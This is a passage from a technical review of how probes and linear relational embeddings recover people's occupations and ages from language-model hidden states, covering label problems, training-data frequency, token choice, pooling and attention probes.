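Reference competition lowers a probe's score against the dataset's labels. If the hidden state describes a law firm, a probe that reads it correctly won't output the label "actor". The effect on faithfulness is less predictable, because the model and the LRE may give the same answer about the wrong entity. Rohweder and colleagues describe individual cases but don't count how many of the 821 people are affected, so reference competition may explain many or few of the occupation errors.

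A simple test is to have the model describe each person and then rerun the probe on those it identifies correctly. Another is to add a detail before the name, such as a country or year of birth, to separate the two candidates. The detail must not reveal the job, because a probe given "the actor Barry Sobel" could get the answer from the word "actor".

### People with several occupations

A dataset that records only one job per person can cause a probe's correct answer to be marked wrong. Bill Bradley played professional basketball and later became a US senator. If the dataset labels him "politician", a probe that answers "basketball player" is marked wrong. If 30 percent of the people in a dataset have two equally prominent jobs, and the label is one of the two at random, even a probe that reads both jobs perfectly can't be expected to score above 85 percent.

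The 2023 dataset has only one answer per subject. This affects which people Hernandez and colleagues test, though they argue that it does not affect their results, because they compare the LRE with the answer the model gives. If GPT-J answers "politician" and the label is "basketball player", they drop the person from the test set. GPT-J may have named a second job for some of the nearly 700 people whose occupation it supposedly gets wrong. The wording of the prompt may also add to this number, since "works professionally as a" fits "lawyer" better than "actor", which needs "an".

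Dropping people whose job label in the dataset differs from the model's answer can raise the LRE's score. A probe trained on all 821 people doesn't have this advantage.

When people have had more than one job, the remedy is to list every job each person has held and count any of them as correct. The baseline must be scored the same way. If 40 percent of the people are mainly actors and another 15 percent have acted on the side, always answering "actor" is right 55 percent of the time instead of 40. Training a separate yes-or-no probe for each occupation also works, because a person can then be both a politician and a basketball player.

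### Answers that share a first token

Scoring only the first token mostly raises scores. In the relation that pairs people with the university they attended, 29 of the 69 universities have names that begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo's top token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. An LRE that always returned "University" would therefore match the model for 59 percent of people, which is also the faithfulness they report for the relation. That score is no evidence that the LRE can distinguish the University of Chicago from the University of Oslo.

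Rohweder and colleagues measured how common the problem is by counting the answers in each relation that share a first token with another answer. The share is above 25 percent in 6 of the 47 relations and is highest for mothers' names (61 percent) and fathers' names (58 percent). Occupations rarely overlap. Even LLaMA-13B's tokenizer, which produces more overlaps than GPT-J's, gives the 31 jobs 29 different first tokens.

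First-token scoring can also lower a score when a correct answer has more than one form. In Rohweder and colleagues' experiment on capitals and largest cities, OLMo output "Sao" where the label was "São", and "Delhi" would have counted as wrong because the label was "New Delhi". For occupation, "film actor" would likewise count as wrong if the label were "actor".

Comparing complete answers solves most of these problems. For a trained probe, the easiest way is to make each full name its own class, so the probe never has to predict a token. Calculating the majority baseline on first tokens also helps, and would have shown immediately that the score for universities was misleading.

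### Age labels and the date

Because age changes every year, a model trained on decades of news will have seen many ages for the same politician.

If all the age labels in a dataset refer to one date, this makes no difference to a linear probe:

age = date − birth year

Everyone's age is measured at the same date, so flipping the signs of the weights and adjusting the constant turns a regression that predicts birth year into one that predicts age. Labels that are ten years old work just as well, because the constant corrects for the difference.

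Age labels contain errors when they come from texts of different dates. If the probe reads only a name, the hidden state contains no information about which date applies. With dates spread evenly over 20 years, even a probe that recovers the birth year perfectly would typically be off by about six years in its estimate of age. If birth years have a standard deviation of 15 years, that probe can still explain 87 percent of the variation in the labels. Mixed dates therefore lower the score, but they can't reduce a strong signal to chance by themselves. Converting every label to a birth year removes the error.

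Tokenizers can make a probe for age look better than it is. LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so if a researcher scores only the first token of "43", any answer in the forties counts as right. The false perfect scores for years on OLMo would also have distorted a comparison between relations. Rohweder and colleagues' main result is a correlation of 0.74 between faithfulness and a separate measure of what the model is ready to output about a subject. The correlation would have been 0.42 if they had not corrected two of the 28 relations, presidents' birth years and election years. A probe that predicts the number itself by regression avoids the tokenizer.

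### Ages cut into groups

Many datasets sort people into age groups instead of giving exact ages, and the groups differ between datasets. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for bias in image generators, uses 0–30, 31–60 and 60+, which puts a 60-year-old in two groups. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) has language models play people who are "under 44" or "over 45". The Trustpilot experiment of Lauscher and colleagues uses under 35 and over 45. A 40-year-old is in the middle group of the first scheme, in the younger group of the second, and excluded from the third. Scores from such datasets are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and the same people.

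Some age labels, such as "occupation age", record the age associated with an occupation rather than a person's actual age. For example, *DebFilter* (2026), which also deals with image generators, reports that prompts with "clockmaker" or "philosopher" produced only older people, while prompts with "barista" or "student" produced only younger people. Using such associations as labels for real people would mark every 25-year-old clockmaker as old, and a probe that correctly read the clockmaker's age would be scored as wrong.

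Grouping also discards the order of ages. A classifier's loss penalizes putting a 31-year-old in the youngest group as heavily as putting an 80-year-old there. People near a boundary are easy to misplace, which lowers the score. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 25 to 65, and a probe estimates them with a typical error of five years. If the boundary is at 45, the probe puts about 10 percent of people in the wrong group, almost all of them close to 45.

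The loss is much larger if a researcher trains a separate yes-or-no probe for the middle group. For example, a model might encode age perfectly along one direction, from young to old, and the dataset might have equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people. A linear probe can only split this line at one point, so it can't separate the middle-aged from both of the other groups. Its accuracy is at most 67 percent, which is also the score for answering "not middle-aged" every time. If it ranks people by their position on the line, all the middle-aged rank above one group and below the other, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

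An MLP probe could divide the line at two points and classify everyone correctly. Its success, alongside the linear probe's failure, would look like strong evidence for a nonlinear encoding of age, even though the encoding is a straight line and the labels caused the failure. A single linear probe with a score for each of the three groups avoids this problem. If x is the position on the line, with zero in the middle, the probe can use the scores −x, c and x, where c is a positive constant. The middle group then has the highest score whenever x is between −c and c. A regression on age in years also works, and it shows whether the probe is off by two years or by forty.

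## What the model learned about the person from its training data

A probe can recover a person's occupation from their name only if the model learned something about that person and made it available in its representation of the name. Researchers have tested what this requires by training small models from scratch on invented facts, which lets them change the training text and keep everything else the same. The evidence for large pretrained models is mostly correlational, because researchers don't retrain them just to measure the effect of having less text about one person.

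### How stored facts reach the hidden state at a name

A person's full name usually has no vector of its own. "Miles Davis" enters the model as separate tokens, and many other people are called Miles or Davis, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can retrieve anything about the musician. Attention does the combining when it brings information from "Miles" to "Davis". The feed-forward step can then act as a lookup. Leaving out constants, and with ReLU standing in for whatever curve a particular model uses, it computes

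feed-forward(a) = Σ ReLU(kᵢ·a) vᵢ

Each kᵢ responds to some pattern in the hidden state a, and the layer adds vᵢ when that pattern is present. If one kᵢ responds to the combination of "Miles" and "Davis", its vᵢ can add a component that makes "trumpet" or "jazz" more likely later. Hernandez and colleagues describe this enrichment, which takes place over many layers.

Rohweder and colleagues summarise the account of factual recall that Geva and others had developed by 2023. In this account, feed-forward layers first add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. This lookup depends mostly on the subject's name and little on the words before it. Information about the relation, such as "plays the", then moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention heads extract the requested attribute.

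A probe at the name reads the hidden state before this selection. If the name rarely appeared in the training data, there may be no kᵢ that responds to it. The layers then add little information about the person, and the probe can use only the spelling of the name.

### Subject vectors as sums of attribute vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues describe mathematically what an enriched vector could look like. In their theory, a subject's vector is a sum of components, one for each relation, and a small nonlinear network selects the component for the relation in the prompt.

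Take two relations, occupation and century of birth, and give each of four possible answers a code of two numbers:

musician = (1, 1)  physicist = (1, −1)

19th century = (−1, 1)  20th century = (−1, −1)

The vector for a person puts the code for occupation first and the code for the century second. Miles Davis was born in 1926 and Marie Curie in 1867, so

Miles Davis = (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1, −1) = (1, 1, −1, −1)

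Marie Curie = (1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1) = (1, −1, −1, 1)

A linear probe can distinguish the musician from the physicist using only the second number, and it can read the century from the fourth. A trained model would spread the codes over many coordinates, but a linear probe can still separate them as long as the components for different relations point in sufficiently different directions.

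The model itself has to output only the answer to the question in the prompt. Let j be 1 if the prompt asks for the occupation and 2 if it asks for the century. For each number x in block ℓ, the network computes

ReLU(x − 2|j − ℓ|) − ReLU(−x − 2|j − ℓ|)

When ℓ = j, this equals x, so the requested code passes through unchanged. For the other block, the network subtracts at least 2 from a number that is at most 1, so both terms are zero. A linear probe can still read the codes because the network stores them linearly and only selects between them nonlinearly.

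Ravfogel and colleagues prove that 6R·log₂N + 1 coordinates are enough to store R relations for N subjects in this way, which is 1,153 coordinates for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. When they trained one-layer transformers on random facts with that many subjects and relations, 128 coordinates were enough for perfect recall, and a linear map fitted on some subjects recovered the attributes of others almost perfectly.

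In a control version, the subjects' input vectors stayed frozen at random values during training. With 512 coordinates, these models also learned every fact, but linear readout from the subject's vector fell to chance. A nonlinear probe could not have done better on new subjects, because a random vector contains no information about a randomly assigned fact. These models stored the facts in the weights of later steps, which are not in the vector the probe reads, so a model can answer every question correctly even when every probe on that vector fails.

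Another experiment tested whether the feed-forward network had memorised particular facts. Ravfogel and colleagues assigned new random facts to the subjects and computed vectors that would encode them linearly. They put these vectors into the trained model without changing or retraining the rest of it. The model answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts, as expected if the feed-forward network only selects facts from the vectors.

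The components of a vector interfere with each other when it has too few coordinates for all of them. With 48 coordinates for 16 relations, the model got 59 percent of the facts right. In 84 percent of its errors it gave another attribute of the same subject, like giving someone's birthplace when asked for their job. The correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. An attribute can therefore be partly readable from a crowded vector and still rank below the subject's other attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues haven't tested whether pretrained models make such errors for the same reason.

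Random facts are the hardest to store because learning one doesn't help with another. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 ordinary sentences about real people, companies, films and other subjects, with five wordings for each fact. The model recalled 99.4 percent of the facts in a test sample. For people left out of the probe's training set, a linear probe on the input vectors found the right answer 85 percent of the time, averaged over the relations for people, but only 57 percent of the time one layer later. They attribute the drop to next-word prediction, and Hernandez and colleagues explain a drop in the later layers of GPT-J the same way. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave every subject and answer its own token in a similar experiment, the probe's accuracy rose above 97 percent across all subjects. Part of the difficulty with real names may therefore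 come from their being split into several tokens.

### Biographies in one wording and in several

The clearest evidence that training text can determine whether a probe succeeds comes from *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024). They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. Each biography had six sentences, one for each attribute. They trained GPT-2-style models on the biographies, then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach a model how to answer questions, but the model could learn facts about the test people only from their biographies.

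In one version, the model was trained on a single biography of each person, with the attributes always in the same order. It learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. In another version, each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled, and the model answered 96.6 percent of the questions correctly.

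Allen-Zhu and Li then gave the models only a person's name and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the name. Because a bare name looks unlike the training text, they also let the probe slightly adjust the input vectors, which is why they call it "nearly linear". The probe could reliably recover the attributes only when the model had trained on varied biographies.

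The fixed order explains the difference. If the sentence about the employer always follows the same sentence about the major, the model can predict the employer from the name and the preceding sentences. Training therefore doesn't require the model to make the employer available at the name. When the sentences are shuffled, the employer may come straight after the name, so the model makes better predictions if it has already retrieved the employer at that point.

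A model can learn to recall facts about a person from a single biography if its training data includes varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model on a group of "celebrities" with several varied biographies each and a second group with only one each, then fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on questions about the second group was 86.8 percent, compared with 4.4 percent when the training data didn't include the celebrities. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to store facts about a person at that person's name, and to have done the same for people with only one biography. This may be why probes on real models work for people who are not very famous.

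Because the researchers chose the training text themselves, the difference between 9.7 and 96.6 percent can't come from some people being more famous or having more distinctive names. The experiment includes employer and birth date, which are close to occupation and age, but not occupation or age themselves. It is less clear how far the result carries over to models trained on the web, where nearly everyone with a Wikipedia page is described in many wordings.

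The experiment also shows a problem with testing whether the model can state a fact before blaming the probe for missing it. A model that can complete "She had a professional role at" inside a memorised biography may still not encode the employer at the person's name. The test question should therefore use wording that is unlikely to occur in the training text, and none of the person's other attributes should come before it.

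### How often a subject and its answer appear together

In real training data, famous people appear more often and in more wordings. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* measures frequency by counting how often the subject and object of a fact, such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles", appear in the same training sequence. It then compares the average count for each relation with the quality of that relation's LRE. It measures quality by causality, which is the share of edits that switch the model's answer to the intended one.

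The researchers searched about two trillion tokens of the OLMo models' public training data for roughly 10,000 names and terms. How often a subject and object appeared together had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the object. For example, how often the data mentions John Lennon together with the Beatles predicts causality better than how often it mentions Lennon overall.

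The relationship looks like a threshold. The paper counts a causality above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear, and relations reached this level on average once their subjects and objects had appeared together often enough:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The researchers also tested checkpoints of the OLMo models from different stages of training. A relation that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens usually already had a good LRE, so the number of co-occurrences mattered more than the stage of training.

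A model can recall facts that appear in its training data less often than the threshold, even without a good linear map for them. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars after five worked examples, but causality for this relation was only 44 percent. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. Similarly, a model might be able to state an obscure person's occupation even though a linear method has trouble finding it.

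The researchers say they cannot draw causal conclusions because they lacked the resources to retrain the models with some facts made rarer. Frequent relations also differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, countries and capitals appear together in many kinds of sentence, so the correlation could partly reflect variety of wording, which Allen-Zhu and Li manipulated. The thresholds are also averages over a whole relation, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether the training data contained enough about a particular actor.

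Some evidence comes from within a single relation. In the capitals test by Rohweder and colleagues, the LRE got 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset right, but only 5 of the 13 added countries, which appear less often in text. With so few countries, the gap could be partly due to chance.

Counting mentions in the training data works badly for the ages people associate with jobs, because a text can suggest someone's age without stating it. For example, an article about a clockmaker's grandchildren and failing eyesight suggests that he is old. The frequency paper excludes relations such as the link between "pilot" and men for the same reason, since a text can convey that association without using the word "man".

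### Difficult relations in older word embeddings

Before large language models existed, Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017) tried to predict attributes of people, places and other entities from word embeddings, in which each name has one fixed vector. In *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, they reported that some relations were much harder to predict than others. They attributed the difficulty to one-to-many relations, in which an entity can have several correct answers, and to relations that texts don't express in patterns that word embeddings pick up easily. They concluded that low frequency was not the cause.

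The two findings on frequency need not conflict. Word embeddings and LREs are different tools. The later paper also counts how often a subject and object appear together, and a name can be frequent in texts that never mention the attribute.

Occupation has one of the two problems, a one-to-many relation, because many people have had more than one job. But newspapers often put the job right next to the name, as in "the actor Barry Sobel". Age also has a regular pattern, a number after the name, but the number changes every year, and averaging over decades of news would give only a rough estimate of when the person was born. Birth years are more consistent, but texts other than biographies and obituaries seldom mention them. Gupta and colleagues' explanation therefore suggests that age should be harder to recover than occupation, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

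### The entity lens

If a relation's LRE works well only when the answer is already prominent at the subject, its score should be predictable without using the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with a method they call the entity lens, which reads out what a model is ready to output about a person, country or other entity under the neutral prompt "[name] is known for".

The lens uses the same kind of derivatives as an LRE, but it drops the LRE's constant part and takes the derivatives under the neutral prompt:

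lens(s) = mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Here, s is the hidden state at the name, sᵢ is the hidden state for another entity of the same type, and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at that entity. The model's decoder turns the result into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues then look up the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. For Miles Davis and instruments, they would check how high "trumpet" ranks, even though neither the prompt nor the derivatives involved instruments.

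Subtracting sᵢ removes whatever the person shares with the reference people. The token "French" had a median rank of 665 for other French people with eight French reference people, and 47 with none. Similarly, a reference set full of actors might hide that someone is an actor. A second version of the lens therefore leaves out the subtraction and uses the mean of Jᵢs.

Across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness, or 0.77 for the version without the subtraction. The 0.74 correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when all relations of any one subject type, including people, were left out. The table shows where occupation falls. The typical rank comes from the median that Rohweder and colleagues report on a logarithmic scale, and rank 1 is the best.

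| Relation | Subjects per answer | Typical rank of the model's answer | Correct answer in the lens's top five | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital city | 1.0 | 7 | 42% | 0.88 |
| Athlete → sport | 63.6 | 17 | 36% | 0.95 |
| Person → occupation | 26.5 | 550 | 12% | 0.71 |
| Person → father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 1% | 0.07 |
| President → birth year | 1.3 | 27,500 | – | 0.74 |
| Company → chief executive | 1.0 | 31,600 | – | 0.05 |

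Occupation is in the middle. For most people, the name alone does not bring their job to the top of the ranking, and OLMo's free text about a person mentioned the correct job only a quarter of the time. Rohweder and colleagues call this rate of mention prominence. Over the 14 relations for which they measured it, prominence had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the share of correct answers in the lens's top five, so these two quite different measures of what a name evokes partly agree.

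For an actor known for a particular film, the lens may rank words from the film's title above "actor", even though the hidden state contains plenty of information about acting. A trained probe only has to separate actors from people with other jobs, so a low lens rank for "actor" is a poor reason to expect the probe to fail.

The lens predicts differences between relations much better than differences between people. Within the occupation relation, the correlation between the lens's ranks and the LRE's ranks was −0.39, so people whose job ranked higher in the lens tended to have it ranked lower in the LRE. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous names. Across all relations, the median correlation was only 0.24. A researcher could use the lens to guess whether occupation will be easier to recover than fathers' names, but not which actors a probe will fail on.

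There are no lens results for the ages people associate with jobs, because the prompt doesn't suit a subject like "clockmaker". The closest relation, presidents' birth years, fits the theory badly. The birth year typically ranks around 27,500th, as expected since presidents aren't known for the year they were born, yet faithfulness is 0.74.

### The number of possible answers

Some of the exceptions are related to how many possible answers a relation has. An LRE for gender can be faithful even though nobody is known mainly for their gender, because it only has to choose between two answers. For fathers, mothers and chief executives, nearly every subject has a different answer, and the LREs' faithfulness is 26 to 38 percentage points below what the trend with lens score would predict.

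Rohweder and colleagues measure the average number of subjects per answer. By itself, this number predicts faithfulness only weakly, with a correlation of 0.36 that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Controlling for it raises the lens score's correlation with faithfulness slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, so the two seem to contribute separately. Unique answers don't make a relation unreadable, since every country has a different capital and the LRE still works well for capitals. A country's capital is also among the first things OLMo is likely to say about it, whereas a company's chief executive is nowhere near the top.

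Occupations repeat often enough across people that a linear map can apply what it learned from one musician to another.

### Other models and the evidence from frequency

OLMo gives the most favourable result. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models and also tried the logit lens, an older and simpler method that applies the model's decoder directly to the hidden state. The table gives each method's rank correlation with LRE faithfulness, with the subtraction included in the entity lens.

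| Model | Entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The correlation is positive on all seven models, but the logit lens does as well or better on three of them. On GPT-J, the source of most published LRE scores for occupation, the entity lens accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the relations' ranks. The correlation also depends on how the neutral prompt is written. On Qwen3 8B it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 over eight prompts, and adding a line break before the original prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66. The researchers tried these variations because the first result was low, so the higher figures are less convincing than if they had fixed the prompt in advance.

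On OLMo, the lens predicted faithfulness better than simple counts from the model's training data. The number of documents that mention the answer had a correlation of 0.57 with faithfulness, the number that mention both subject and answer had 0.46, and the number that mention the subject had only 0.14. The 0.46 is well below the 0.82 in the earlier frequency paper, but the two figures use different OLMo models, counting methods and measures of LRE quality, so the gap doesn't mean that either is wrong.

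In one experiment that went beyond correlation, Rohweder and colleagues replaced the athlete-dependent part of the LRE for athletes' sports with the output of the entity lens, in the version without the subtraction. This hybrid named the right sport for 21 of 24 athletes, compared with 22 for the intact LRE. For playing positions, the hybrid got 18 right and the LRE 19, but for capitals the hybrid got only 7 of 22 countries right and the LRE 12. When the lens output came from an entity of the wrong type, the hybrid got 3 sports, 6 positions and no capitals right. For athletes, then, most of what the LRE needs from the hidden state is available before the prompt specifies a relation. However, the experiment changed only the LRE and not the language model, so it doesn't show how OLMo itself finds the answer.

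### Invented people and made-up jobs

A linear relation may also make it easier for a model to answer when it has learned nothing about the person. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tests four chat models on 15 relations, including occupation, with 200 invented names for each. One question is "What is Busu Bobaka by profession?" The model should decline to answer because he doesn't exist. Mistral Small 3, a larger model tested in a further check, answered that he is a YouTuber.

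To measure linearity, the paper trains a linear map from subjects to objects for each relation, using real facts, and calculates how much closer the map brings a subject to its object on facts outside the training set:

Δcos = mean of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer for invented subjects, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across the four models. The paper's proposed explanation is that a linear map will turn any subject into an object of the right kind, even a subject the model has never encountered. Nonlinear relations lack this shortcut, so the model is more likely to detect that it has no answer.

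This evidence is again correlational, and the number of possible answers is a serious alternative explanation. It may be easier to make up an answer when it is a continent than when it is the name of someone's father. When the researchers controlled for the effective number of answers, a count that gives rare answers less weight, linearity was no longer a significant predictor (p = 0.09), although linearity remained significant with five other controls. The prompt also mattered, as hallucinations almost disappeared when it instructed the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

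A researcher who trains a probe on the model's own answers could also use invented names to find any default job the model gives to unfamiliar people. The researcher could then check how much of the probe's agreement with the model on real people comes from predicting that default.

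## Which layer, token and person the probe reads

The one hidden state that a probe reads may not contain a person's occupation, even if the language model has learned it or has just processed a sentence that states it.

In "Greg is a nurse", the hidden state at "Greg" can't depend on the words after it. If Greg is an invented person, no probe that reads the hidden state at his name can beat the majority baseline at any layer, even though the model will answer "nurse" when asked about him. The hidden states at "nurse" and at the full stop can encode his job.

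### The name, the end of the prompt and the layer

The last token of a well-known person's name is a sensible place to probe for a stored fact about them, because the early layers add such facts there. The representation at the last token of the prompt can contain information from anywhere earlier in the prompt, but which information it contains depends on what the model has to predict next.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tests this with texts that place objects in seven boxes, add, remove or move some of them, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Linear probes read the hidden state at the final "the" in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for whether an object was in the box named at the end reached nearly 0.9 accuracy (chance is about 0.5). Probes for which box held each object, regardless of the box named at the end, stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12).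 The paper concludes that the model gathers a box's contents only after the prompt identifies the box. By analogy, if a nurse's biography ends with "Greg's favourite food is", the final hidden state may contain a lot of information about food and little about nursing.

Probe results also depend on the layer. On Pythia-70M, a profession probe failed at the final layer but worked one layer earlier, and LREs for most relations get worse in late layers. Feng and colleagues read occupations at layer 20 of Tulu-2-13b but the link between a job and a name at layer 15. Trying every layer and reporting the best one can produce a false success. With 40 layers, 100 test people and two equally common classes, random guessing would score about 61 percent at the best layer if the layers' scores were independent. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller, but researchers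 should still choose the layer using people outside the test set.

Even at the right layer and token, a probe can miss an attribute if it reads only part of the hidden state. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, to tell whether a given person performed an action or received it. Probes that read the whole hidden state at the end of the sentence were right about 98 percent of the time on three open models. They then isolated the part of the hidden state built from up to 16 directions that each make a particular output word more likely. Probes that read only this part scored 57 to 59 percent, slightly worse than probes that read a random part of the same size. Probes that read the remainder scored 95 to 98 percent.

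### Averages over tokens

When researchers don't know which token contains the attribute, they often average the hidden states of all N tokens, which is called mean pooling. For a linear probe, this is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores:

w·[(1/N) Σ hₜ] = (1/N) Σ w·hₜ

Averaging over tokens can dilute a signal that appears at only one token. Suppose one token in a 100-token biography shifts the probe's score by +2 for nurses and −2 for professors, and every token's score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads only that token has an accuracy of Φ(2), or 98 percent. Averaging shrinks the signal to 2/100 = 0.02 and, if the noise is independent across tokens, shrinks the noise to 1/√100 = 0.1. The signal is then 0.2 standard deviations, and accuracy falls to Φ(0.2), or 58 percent.

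Averaging over tokens helps when every token carries a weak signal. If each of 100 tokens shifts the score by 0.2 standard deviations, with independent noise, a probe on one token is 58 percent accurate and a probe on the average is 98 percent accurate. Averaging therefore works well for a long letter with many faint signs of the writer's age, but if a biography uses the word "nurse" only once, it is better to probe a single token.

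Max pooling takes the highest score of any token, so one strong token can decide the result, even if it is an outlier. In the 100-token example, the highest score from noise alone is typically about 2.5, which is more than the signal of 2.

No single way of choosing or pooling tokens works best across published comparisons. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scores sentences for environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and max pooling worked best for the other two. In tests by the research group EleutherAI, mean pooling generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets, which included the Bias in Bios biographies, but lost to it on another.

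A probe's training position also has to match its test position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimates directions at the last token and then applies them to every token. Max pooling lowered the scores, which the paper takes as evidence that the directions don't transfer between positions. A probe trained on all tokens might have done better.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. It has a query vector q, which sets the weight of each token, and a vector v, which scores the tokens:

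aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₛ)

score = Σ aₜ (v·hₜ)

If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the probe is an ordinary mean probe. In a 100-token biography, if q·h is 7 higher at "nurse" than at every other token, "nurse" gets 92 percent of the weight, which removes most of the dilution. Probes with several heads learn several pairs of q and v and add up their scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the single-head version to Kantamneni and colleagues, who included it in their experiments with sparse autoencoders.

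Attention probes have shown modest gains. On hidden states from two small Gemma models, EleutherAI found that attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, while those with one head had mixed results. Where last-token probes had beaten mean probes, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though an attention probe that weights late positions strongly enough is a last-token probe.

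An attention probe also needs data to learn which tokens to weight. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports diagnostic runs in which attention probes trained on unbalanced classes did consistently worse than mean probes. The paper suggests that when the rarer class has few examples, training does little to make the probe attend to the relevant tokens. With balanced classes, attention probes came close to mean probes on short texts from one dataset but remained substantially worse on long ones. An attention probe trained on a few hundred biographies could therefore miss an occupation that a probe at the right token would find.

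A probe's attention weights show which words it relies on. On the Bias in Bios dataset, EleutherAI's single-head probe attended to words related to gender, which would be a warning sign for anyone measuring profession.

If an attention probe succeeds after a linear probe on the last token fails, the information was most likely at another token. The result is not evidence that the information is encoded nonlinearly, because the attention probe still uses v to score each hidden state with a weighted sum.

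### "I think the age of this user is"

The informal experiment on user age in Llama-3.2-3B appended this sentence to every conversation. The method comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They built a display that shows chatbot users what can be inferred about them from the model's hidden states. On LLaMa2Chat-13B, they trained "reading" probes at the end of the appended sentence and "control" probes at the end of the user's last message, before any appended sentence.

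At the final "is" of the appended sentence, the model has to predict a word or number for the user's age. Attention can collect clues from the whole conversation, and later layers can combine them into an answer, so a probe there reads the result of a calculation that the sentence triggered. At the end of the user's message, the model is preparing a reply, so a probe there tests whether information about age is present when nobody has asked for it. If a probe succeeds only after the appended sentence, the model can work out the user's age when prompted but may not do so in an ordinary conversation.

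The table shows the validation accuracy of both kinds of probe at their best layers, and how often adding each probe's direction to the hidden states changed the model's replies as intended. GPT-4 judged the changes on 30 questions per trait.

| Trait | Accuracy after the appended sentence | Accuracy at the end of the message | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
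| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The appended sentence raised accuracy for age by only two points, so most of the information was already readable before it. The control probes were better for steering on all four traits, though for age by only three questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that these probes steer better because they learned from hidden states that the model was using for many tasks. Language models wrote the conversations, as in the Llama experiment, so clues were plentiful. With fewer clues, the appended sentence might make a larger difference.

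Prompting for an answer can also produce a misleading one. When the prompt calls for an age but the conversation contains no clue, a probe may read the model's default guess. Other instructions can also interfere with the answer. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite." before their passages about two people, the share of passages for which Tulu answered every question correctly fell from 100 to 7 percent. Probes on the hidden states of the passage still recovered every fact in 98 percent of cases.

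### Two people, two occupations, one vector

When a text describes several people, a probe may recover an occupation without identifying whose it is. Suppose a hidden state at the end of a text has two coordinates, where x₁ encodes the job of the first person mentioned and x₂ that of the second, with 1 for a doctor and 0 for a nurse.

| Text | (x₁, x₂) | Is a doctor mentioned? | Is Alice the doctor? |
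|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a doctor. Bob is a nurse. | (1, 0) | yes | yes |
| Bob is a doctor. Alice is a nurse. | (1, 0) | yes | no |
| Alice is a nurse. Bob is a doctor. | (0, 1) | yes | no |
| Bob is a nurse. Alice is a doctor. | (0, 1) | yes | yes |
| Alice is a nurse. Bob is a nurse. | (0, 0) | no | no |

A linear probe can tell whether the text mentions a doctor on every row by checking whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than ½. No probe can reliably tell whether Alice is the doctor, because the first two texts have the same vector but different answers, as do the next two. If these four texts are equally common, any probe, linear or not, is right on them half the time.

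Alice's job is in the vector all along. If the researcher uses only texts that mention Alice first, a linear probe can read x₁ and be right every time. If the vector has a third coordinate p, which is 1 when Alice comes first and 0 when she comes second, the answer is

p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂

This formula multiplies coordinates together, which a weighted sum can't do, so a linear probe still fails on some of the texts.

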